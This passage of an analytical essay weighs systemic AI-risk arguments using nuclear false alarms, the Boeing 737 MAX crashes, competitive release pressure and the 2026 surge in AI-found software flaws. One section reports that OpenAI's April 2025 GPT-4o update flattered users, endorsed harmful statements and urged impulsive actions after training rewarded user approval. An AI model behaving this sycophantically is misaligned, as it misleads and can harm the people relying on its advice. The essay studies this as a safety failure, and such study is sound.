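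These cases differ greatly from the cyclones in the risk equation. Nobody could have evacuated the cities in 30 minutes, so exposure was almost fixed, and people could do little about vulnerability. The hazard was a mistaken launch, and people reduced it by changing the system around the weapons. NORAD moved its tests to another site, stopped using the attack format for line checks and installed a screen that showed its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Others have proposed taking American missiles off high alert, which would give everybody more time.

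This evidence supports the claim that a reliable technology can be unsafe when the systems around it are poor. It gives less support to the claim that machine learning researchers should work on those systems, because none of the repairs needed machine learning.

### From a war to a catastrophe with AI

Nuclear war would be terrible without any connection to AI. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post from 2022 that Hendrycks co-wrote, the concern is that conflict between great powers could also lead to a catastrophe involving AI. The argument has four steps:

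1. Automated cyberattacks on a large scale take down infrastructure such as power grids.
2. The attacks cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers.
3. Countries in conflict look for devastating new weapons, including ones they would otherwise leave alone.
4. This makes weaponised AI, power-seeking AI and other unprecedented weapons made with the help of AI more likely.

The first two steps are plausible but far from certain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a mechanism that would strengthen the link between them. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each country has more reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis starts, and the crisis can then escalate faster. The third step resembles their argument that a government may build autonomous weapons despite the danger of accidents because it expects a rival to build them. The obvious precedent is the atomic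 bomb, which the United States developed in a hurry during a world war.

Each added step in a chain like this makes the last one less likely. If each step had a one in ten chance of leading to the next, only one large cyberattack in 1,000 would lead to the last step. But wars have many causes besides cyberattacks, and any of them could start the chain at the third step. Better advice for leaders, if it works, might therefore do more to stop the chain than better cybersecurity.

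The post lists the objection that if nuclear weapons are not much of a threat to humanity's survival, a third world war probably is not either, so improving security in general would do little to prevent extinction. Under this objection, only the security of particular AI models might still matter.

This objection is about the direct effects of the war, but the argument is about what countries build because of it. A war could leave most of humanity alive and still lead countries to build reckless AI weapons. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that the war would not increase the danger from AI. They could argue that a nuclear war might destroy the factories and power stations that advanced AI needs, and so delay it by decades. Whether the danger increases depends on whether the great powers would spend more time fighting or preparing to fight. A long period of hostility in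 which the factories survive seems the most dangerous case for AI, and a sudden nuclear exchange the least dangerous. People who care about the hundreds of millions who might die in a nuclear war have reason enough to prevent it, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival.

### What a forecaster could add to an alarm

In these cases, the proposed AI forecaster could have given the officers an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. The less likely an attack was beforehand, the more likely the alarm was false.

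Suppose that serious false alarms happen once every 137 days, a chance of about 0.0073 a day. Suppose also that a real attack always causes an alarm, and that on a quiet day the chance of a real attack is one in a million. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) ≈ P(attack) ÷ (P(attack) + P(false alarm)) = 0.000001 ÷ 0.007301

This is about 1 in 7,300. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand a day, the same alarm has a 12 per cent chance of being real. A forecaster that could distinguish these two situations would give the officers important information.

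The AI would also do harm if it were wrong. If it estimated the chance of an attack during the crisis at one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the officers would think the alarm was 58 per cent likely to be real.

The satellites and radars are more useful than the forecast. Suppose the satellites and radars would miss a real attack one time in a thousand, and would never detect anything when the fault is in NORAD's computers. If the officers check and find nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls from 12 per cent back to about 1 in 7,300, even during the crisis. In 1979 the officers made this check in about a minute.

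Petrov was in a harder position because he had to wait for the radars. He thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, which is the kind of consideration Hendrycks and colleagues want AI advisers to raise. But he was guessing about American strategy and could have been wrong. Soviet planners also worried about a strike aimed only at their leaders, which might have needed fewer missiles. An adviser that listed both a false alarm and such a strike as possibilities would have been more balanced than Petrov, but perhaps less helpful.

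Forecasts would probably be most valuable long before an alarm. An adviser could have told American leaders in the 1970s that the Soviet missile programme might have a defensive purpose. Hendrycks and his co-author suggest that better forecasts could prevent hasty AI releases by people who wrongly believe their competitors are ahead. Such a mistaken belief can last for years, which leaves time to correct it.

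### Why a good score is not enough

According to the post, forecasting world events was well beyond the models of 2022. Models have improved enormously since then, which raises the question of what a high forecasting score would prove about a model's advice in a nuclear crisis.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

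For common events this works well, but it hardly distinguishes between forecasters of rare ones. Suppose that some kind of disaster has a true chance of one in a thousand on each occasion. One forecaster correctly says one in a thousand, and another says one in 100,000. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The good forecaster can expect a score of 0.000999 and the bad one a score of 0.001000. The bad forecaster has underestimated the danger a hundredfold, but the scores differ by only about one millionth. Over 1,000 occasions there is also a 37 per cent chance that the disaster never happens, in which case the bad forecaster gets the better score.

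A test that mixes elections, prices and border disputes would hide this difference. An AI model could beat the best human forecasters on such a test and still be badly wrong about nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-author list the related criticism that forecasting tests would have to cover decades of history to measure how well a model predicts rare disasters. They also cite the writer Nassim Taleb, who argues that relying on forecasts makes people more vulnerable to rare disasters and gives them a false sense of security.

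More history would help, but the public record of near misses has large gaps. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo more than 30 years later. Brown had advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" and to fix the problems with as little publicity as possible. A model trained on public sources in 2000 would have underestimated how often such alarms occur. It might also have treated Petrov's decision as the only thing that kept a false alarm from causing a war.

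A model could avoid some of these problems by explaining its estimate. An officer can check a claim that the radars are working and have detected nothing, but not whether one in a thousand is the right probability. The advice that is easiest to verify may therefore be more useful than the forecast.

### Advice that nobody took

Even an accurate forecast helps only if somebody acts on it. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended that a single manager take charge of the contracts for NORAD's new computers, but the responsible division rejected the idea. In 1978 GAO reported that the management was fragmented and the computers inadequate, and recommended a redesign. According to a later GAO summary, nobody took effective action, and the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test data appeared on NORAD's screens.

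This is an imperfect example of an ignored forecast, because GAO had warned about poor management and computers with too little capacity, not about test data, and Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that the divided command structure contributed to the alarms of June 1980. Still, the frightening alarms had more influence than several years of reports, much as the worst cyclones did in Bangladesh. Approval for a new computer facility normally took 12 to 18 months. After the alarms, NORAD got approval for its separate test site in less than two months.

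Carter's officials had good advice about the Soviet complaint, too. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser in the State Department, thought the draft reply to Brezhnev was "gratuitously insulting". The hardliners sent it anyway. Shulman understood how the message would sound in Moscow, and it is hard to see why an AI model making the same point would have had more success. A model might have seemed impartial, but the hardliners could just as easily have said it didn't understand the Soviet Union.

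Information had more effect when it became part of a procedure. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the crews at any sign of a missile attack. After that, the officer usually had to look at the direct sensor data first, so the data could change the decision without anyone having to argue for it. AI advice might work in a similar way if a government decided before a crisis what its officials must check before they act, and which of those checks a model could do faster.

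### Relying on the adviser

Making AI advice part of a procedure is also dangerous because officials may come to depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people who supervise a model may defer to it too much unless they know when to trust it and when to override it. Petrov and the American officers could override their computers because they had another way to judge the situation. Petrov also knew that his system was new and unreliable, whereas officials would find it harder to doubt a model that had given good advice for ten years.

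An AI adviser would be little help if it used the same faulty data as everyone else. In June 1980, a model at SAC that received only NORAD's messages would have received the same twos as the staff. It might have detected, as they did, that the numbers made no sense. But if it had turned them into a confident summary, it would have hidden the best clue that the computer was broken. An adviser therefore needs its own connection to the sensors, and officials need to be able to see the raw data.

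Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who decided whether the country was under attack remain separate from those who decided how to respond, since both tasks would be extremely stressful and called for different kinds of judgement. There was no formal study of the question, but nobody they asked disagreed. The same division would make sense for AI. If one model both assesses the threat and recommends the response, a single mistake affects both, and the recommendation will seem to confirm the assessment.

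Catching errors can also create false security. Because people had caught the error in the first alarm, Brown concluded that the warning system was fundamentally sound. After the alarms of 1980 he told Carter that the situation was "very serious", though he still trusted the human safeguards. Shulman had complained of complacency about false alerts, and Sagan argues that defence officials persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the problems behind the earlier alarms, but that the system still produced false reports.

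Leaders who trust their advisers may also take more risks. Suppose a good AI adviser halves the chance that a crisis turns into a war. If leaders feel safer and get into three times as many crises, the total risk of war rises by half. No one knows whether leaders would react so strongly, but a test would miss the effect if it measured only the quality of advice during a crisis and didn't also count the crises.

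## Faulty products released under pressure

Boeing employees noticed signs of a dangerous flaw in the 737 MAX airliner before it entered service. The company sold the aircraft anyway, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as an example of danger from competitive pressure. In a smaller case closer to their subject, AI, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered its users. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

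### An old airframe with new engines

Much of the public evidence on the MAX comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month inquiry. They judge Boeing and its regulator harshly, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed the managers who ran the programme.

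In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing was inclined to respond with a completely new aircraft, and the head of its airliner division told staff in January 2011 that he did not expect to put new engines on the existing 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

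The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low on the ground, so the larger engines did not fit in the old position under the wings. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, it added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

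The aircraft had two sensors for measuring this angle, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, and do it again each time the pilots brought it back up.

### Two crashes and a flight that landed

This happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, after a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

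The next day the same aircraft took off with the same faulty sensor and a different crew. The pilots counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

The two Lion Air flights involved the same aircraft and the same fault. The main difference was that somebody in the first cockpit knew what to do. Better information for pilots could therefore have saved lives, but it was probably not a dependable remedy. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, both sent pilots advice that did not mention MCAS by name, and the second crash happened four months later.

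### How the flaw got through

Pilots knew so little about MCAS because Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

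This aim influenced many decisions. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. The same year, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra, computed measure of airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA eventually approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

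Boeing also had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS activated wrongly. In a 2012 simulator test of this failure, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents. No rule required it to tell the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that it had done so.

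In March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. Even the chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had responded slowly to it.

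The MAX should also have had an alert that told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing found this out in August 2017, planned to fix the alert in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft in the meantime.

The FAA missed much of this because it leaves many checks to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. For the MAX, it at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. One of these employees asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and one raised concerns in 2016 about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them properly, and the FAA did not hear of them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had experienced "undue pressure".

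But delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, regulators in other countries do the same, and flying became much safer over the two decades before the crashes. The committee investigated delegation only at Boeing, so it could not compare the 39 per cent with figures for other manufacturers. The way MCAS was classified seems a more likely explanation. The FAA was supposed to keep control of new and safety-critical features, but neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified MCAS as safety-critical.

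Following the rules more strictly might not have helped either. The Department of Transportation's inspector general examined the 737 MAX's certification in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, and that limitations in those processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. An FAA review after the first crash also found no breach of the regulations.

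In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not repaired. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding the fleet would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight. In terms of the risk equation, it would have cut exposure to zero during the time needed to repair the hazard.

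### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI does not estimate how many people came to harm.

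The flaw came from training. OpenAI adjusts a finished model by having it write responses, scoring them with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the thumbs-up signal probably made the problem worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

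Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to it thought that it "felt" slightly off.

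OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then used those clicks as one of its measures in the trial. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well on that measure. If safety layers are pictured as slices of cheese, the training and the trial had a hole in the same place, so the trial could miss a fault that the training had introduced.

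A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the update would seriously harm one user in a million each week. That is 500 people a week among 500 million users, but a one-week trial with 10,000 users would have only a 1 per cent chance of including a user who was seriously harmed.

OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than Boeing did. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. A software company can reduce exposure this quickly, provided the harm is visible within days and people can recover from it.

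OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases, so that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block one even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models earlier and publish the known limitations of even minor updates. These measures are sensible, but announcing them does not show that OpenAI carried them out or that they worked.

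### Where the surroundings came in

The surroundings mattered in three different ways in these cases.

| What the surroundings did | 737 MAX | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to produce the flaw | Competition with Airbus favoured new engines on an old airframe | The company rewarded the model for pleasing users |
| Let the flaw through | Employees' concerns did not reach the FAA | No release test measured flattery, and users' ratings outweighed testers' doubts |
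| Made its effects worse | Pilots did not know about MCAS, and an alert did not work | Many people were asking the model for personal advice |

Both flaws were in the product itself. MCAS would have mishandled a faulty sensor's readings at any airline, and the GPT-4o update would have flattered people on any company's computers. So neither case shows that a model without flaws can lead to catastrophe, which the 2021 argument needs to show. They do show that an organisation's decisions affect whether its products have flaws and whether anyone finds them in time. This is also a reason to work on the systems around AI models, but such work would succeed by making the product better.

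The lesson applies best to AI when the organisation already knows the remedy. After the crashes, Boeing planned to make MCAS compare two sensors, to stop it from activating repeatedly and to recommend simulator training. Comparing two sensors required no scientific discovery, and better management could have produced the same aircraft years earlier. OpenAI could withdraw its update because it had an older version that behaved better. If a company does not know how to give a powerful model the right goals, good management can delay the release but cannot supply the missing knowledge. Organisational reform would therefore probably be less effective against the hardest alignment problems than the MAX case suggests.

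### Leveson's theory of accidents

Nancy Leveson, whose view of safety Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted, thinks it is usually a mistake to ask which of these failures was the real cause. Traditional safety engineering looks for a part that broke and set off a chain of events. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) explains why some engineers gave up that approach after the Second World War. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and most of the official blame fell on pilots. But the Air Force could not blame pilots when four of its 71 new Atlas F ballistic missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service.

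The designers of one silo's lift chose counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. They did not consider that the crew would need to lower the missile, still fuelled, after an exercise. On the first attempt, the missile fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. The counterweights worked as intended, but nobody had thought through how the whole system would operate. Some launches failed because managers under schedule pressure carried on despite signs of trouble.

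*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats accidents as failures of control. A program controls the tail of an aircraft, pilots control the aircraft, managers control its design, and a regulator controls what the managers may sell. To keep what it controls within safe limits, each controller needs a way to act on it, information about its condition and a correct picture of how it works. Accidents happen when nobody sets or enforces the right limits, or when a controller acts on a mistaken picture.

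The MAX fits this theory well, because information was wrong or missing at every level. MCAS acted on a false sensor reading that the nose was too high. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, the chief engineer did not know that it relied on one sensor, and the FAA did not know how powerful it had become. A better sensor would have corrected only the false reading, and the other three problems could still have let another fault cause an accident.

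The theory also explains how a regulator can confuse certification with safety. After a baggage door on a DC-10 airliner failed in a fatal accident near Paris, an FAA administrator replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it," according to Leveson's white paper.

In her book, Leveson adds that companies have less time to learn. Turning a basic discovery into a product took about 30 years on average in the early twentieth century but only two or three by 2011, which left less time for testing. AI companies move even faster. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

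### Safety culture and other indirect factors

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author used these ideas to argue that AI safety researchers think too narrowly about their own influence. Researchers often ask how a project will directly prevent a catastrophe, and prefer projects with a short, clear answer. Hendrycks and his co-author said this neglects causes that work slowly and indirectly. They compared searching for one perfect safety mechanism to believing that computer security is all about firewalls.

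Safety culture was their main example of an indirect factor. They cited Leveson's view that it is the most important factor to fix, and thought machine learning had a poor safety culture, since many researchers rolled their eyes at talk of safety. They proposed making safety research attractive by defining clear problems and funding workshops and prizes. They also thought some technical work improves the culture as a side effect. For example, someone who tries to make a model highly reliable has to get used to thinking about rare failures.

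This argument is hard to test directly, because nobody can run a trial that gives half the world's AI companies a better safety culture and then measure the effect on the risk of human extinction. Hendrycks and his co-author therefore relied on factors that had proved useful in other dangerous industries. This is reasonable, but it does not show how much a workshop or a prize would achieve. They also warned that projects with only an indirect connection to catastrophe can drift from their purpose, and that a factor does not deserve funding merely because it is part of a complex system.

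The two cases support the argument about culture, but they suggest a different remedy. Boeing employees asked the right questions about sensors and repeated activation, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem. In both companies, these doubts had too little influence on the decision to release. Giving these people the power to delay the product would have done more than training others to notice problems.

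### Does blaming the system help anyone?

A sceptic could reply that every accident has some connection to management, regulation and the market, so "the system failed" is true of all accidents and doesn't help an engineer decide what to change. It can also excuse people who made bad decisions.

The early missile projects show that this danger is real. According to Leveson, every designer, manager and engineer on those projects was responsible for safety, and many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until it was too late. The chief project engineer of the Boeing 737 MAX described a similar arrangement to investigators, saying that none of the engineers worked for him "but all of them worked for me".

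The Air Force responded in 1962 by publishing requirements for safety programmes, and the contract for its next missile, the Minuteman, included such a programme. Engineers had to identify hazards early and eliminate or control them before settling the design. The timing matters because, by one estimate Leveson cites, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety are made early in a project.

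In Leveson's later method, engineers list each command in a system and ask how it could be dangerous, for instance by coming at the wrong moment or not coming when someone needs it. For MCAS, one dangerous command is "nose down" when the nose is not too high. The engineers then ask what could produce that command, and a false sensor reading is an obvious answer. A Boeing employee asked almost the same question three years before the first crash, so asking it does not require hindsight.

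Some systemic explanations are still too vague to be useful. Current and former employees told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing had put profit before engineering since its merger with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. They may be right, but people who contact an investigation are not a representative sample, and other things changed in the 20 years between the merger and the MAX. It is much easier to check the claim that Boeing should have repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful, because that claim specifies a decision, who could have made it differently and what they would have learned.

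### Competitive pressure on developers

There is strong evidence of competitive pressure at Boeing. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. In 2018 a senior supervisor at the factory warned that production pressure was damaging quality and suggested halting production. By his account, his manager replied that the military, where such halts were normal, was not a profit-making organisation. His warnings were about the factory, but MCAS was a design flaw, so they are evidence of the pressure but not that it caused the crashes. Boeing's choice of engines and its effort to avoid simulator training link the pressure to MCAS more clearly.

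OpenAI mentions no deadline or competitor in either of its posts. It may still have been under pressure, which a company has little reason to disclose, but the GPT-4o case is better evidence of a weak release process than of competitive pressure.

A race to release first could lead even careful companies to skip safety tests. Suppose two AI companies are about to release similar models, and each can spend another month testing its model for safety. A company earns £100 million if it releases first, £60 million if it releases second and £80 million if both release together. Skipping the tests creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does £300 million of harm, or £30 million on average. The company pays a fifth of this, £6 million, and the public bears the rest. The table shows what one company can expect to earn, in millions of pounds.

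| | The other company tests | The other company skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 80 | 60 |
| It skips the tests | 94 | 74 |

Each company earns £14 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So both skip them and earn £74 million each, although they would have earned £80 million each if both had tested.

The companies could escape this trap without a better safety culture. If the law made them pay for all the harm, skipping the tests would cost £30 million instead of £6 million, and testing would be the better choice in every case. An enforceable rule requiring the tests would also work. Machine learning researchers could help by making the tests faster. If the delay were short enough that the first company earned only £84 million and the second £76 million, testing would be the best choice for both, even without a change in liability law.

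Boeing's experience complicates the case for liability, because the company did pay heavily. By January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The largest discount it could have owed Southwest under the $1 million clause was about $391 million, so simulator training would have been worth that price if it had lowered the chance of such a loss by just over 2 percentage points. Boeing's managers either did not make this calculation or thought the chance was tiny, and the prospect of a fine does little to deter people who do not expect an accident.

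Customers can also change the incentives before anything goes wrong. Southwest's contract penalised Boeing if the regulator asked for more training. A hospital or bank buying an AI system could do the opposite by paying the full price only after an independent tester has approved the system.

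## The surge in software flaws found by AI in 2026

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of AI-driven attacks speculative. Since then, finding flaws in ordinary software has become easy, and repairs have not kept up. On one academic test, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

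### What the record number counts

Most publicly known flaws get a number in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. In October the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. It fixed another 1,093 in November, up from an average of around 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft attributes the increase to AI, and a VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen thinks AI accounts for most of the growth in the CVE list too.

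The surge is real, although a doubling of the list overstates it because some of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that VulnCheck has been assigning numbers to a backlog of flaws that never had any, and that the software platform GitHub is publishing far more security notices than before. But disclosures of serious flaws in important products also rose sharply. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

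A newly discovered flaw has usually been in the program all along, leaving its users vulnerable without their knowledge. Discovery makes them safer only if the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, can repair the flaw before attackers use it.

### From a finding to a repair

The best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also uses its Claude models, including Mythos, to search for flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

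| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received, checked or not | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings for which maintainers released a repair | 629 |

A lower figure for repairs has received more publicity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sources and finds that the 629 repairs in Anthropic's count include these 217. Maintainers had repaired about 12 per cent of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count, or 4 per cent by the ledger's labels.

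VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure". Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ledger grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries in those eight weeks, so many maintainers had probably received their reports only recently. VulnCheck also treats a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws, which may explain the harsh tone.

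The backlog of unrepaired flaws has grown since May. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and repaired 97 of the flaws, according to figures copied to a security mailing list (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The repaired share has since doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but each month maintainers received roughly 650 new reports and repaired about 100 flaws. At that pace they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 flaws that remained in November, even if no more reports arrived.

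Much of the delay comes from deciding which findings are real and which matter. Anthropic found more possible flaws than its reviewers could check, so it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 of them. He concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones, while nine still awaited a decision. The outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but that figure includes real flaws that maintainers may see no reason to repair. Claude also rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way, according to an analysis Cornelißen cites.

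Careful checking seems to help get flaws repaired. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search, in which every finding gets a second check and a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of them. But those projects may have been easier to work with, and an average of eight reports per project is easier to handle than a very large number. Still, if unchecked reports take little effort to send and a lot to read, sending more of them can slow down repairs. Since late October, Stenberg's project, curl, has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was receiving too many.

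### From a repair to a safer user

A software fix protects only the computers it is installed on. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that software makers are fixing more flaws in each update without releasing updates more often, so the daily work of installing them may stay fairly steady. On a single laptop, installing an update with 1,400 fixes takes about as much effort as installing one with 100. But a company may have to test the update on many machines first, and Krebs reports warnings that Microsoft's large updates are straining corporate security teams.

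Organisations typically take three months to patch even flaws that are under attack, according to a finding from the credit-rating firm Moody's reported in Infosecurity Magazine. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. If the three months run from publication, attackers exploit more than half of these flaws before a typical organisation has patched them.

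A repair can even make things worse for people who delay installing it, because attackers can learn from it what was wrong. Google's threat researchers said that attackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws that already have a repair (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The researchers attributed the growth in attacks mainly to these flaws rather than to a flood of flaws known only to attackers. Faster repairs therefore protect users who install updates promptly, but may give everyone else less time to update before an attack.

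The surge makes it harder to decide when to publish a flaw. People who find one usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic made the change because other people using AI increasingly find the same flaws.

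Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that somebody else finds a particular flaw. The chance over 90 days is then about 6 per cent, so waiting that long to publish the flaw is fairly safe. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the chance of discovery is 49 per cent over 90 days and 20 per cent over 30. But publication lets any attacker learn about the flaw, so the shorter wait helps only if it gets maintainers to produce a repair sooner and users to install it.

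Software in critical infrastructure is the hardest to repair quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that some of it cannot be repaired in 30 or 45 days and will agree on a separate timetable with the supplier. Reducing exposure may be quicker. A water company that cannot update a pump controller for a year might be able to disconnect it from the internet in a day, although staff would then have to visit the pump to adjust it.

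Exposure also helps explain which flaws attackers choose. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's list of known attacks in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which run many websites and can usually be reached by anyone on the internet. By contrast, 535 of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft repaired in November let an attacker gain more control over a device, which generally helps only an attacker who already has some access to it. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams decide what to repair first by considering known attacks, exposure and the likely damage to the business, rather than by severity score alone. These criteria are close to the factors in the risk equation.

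### What the steady exploited share shows

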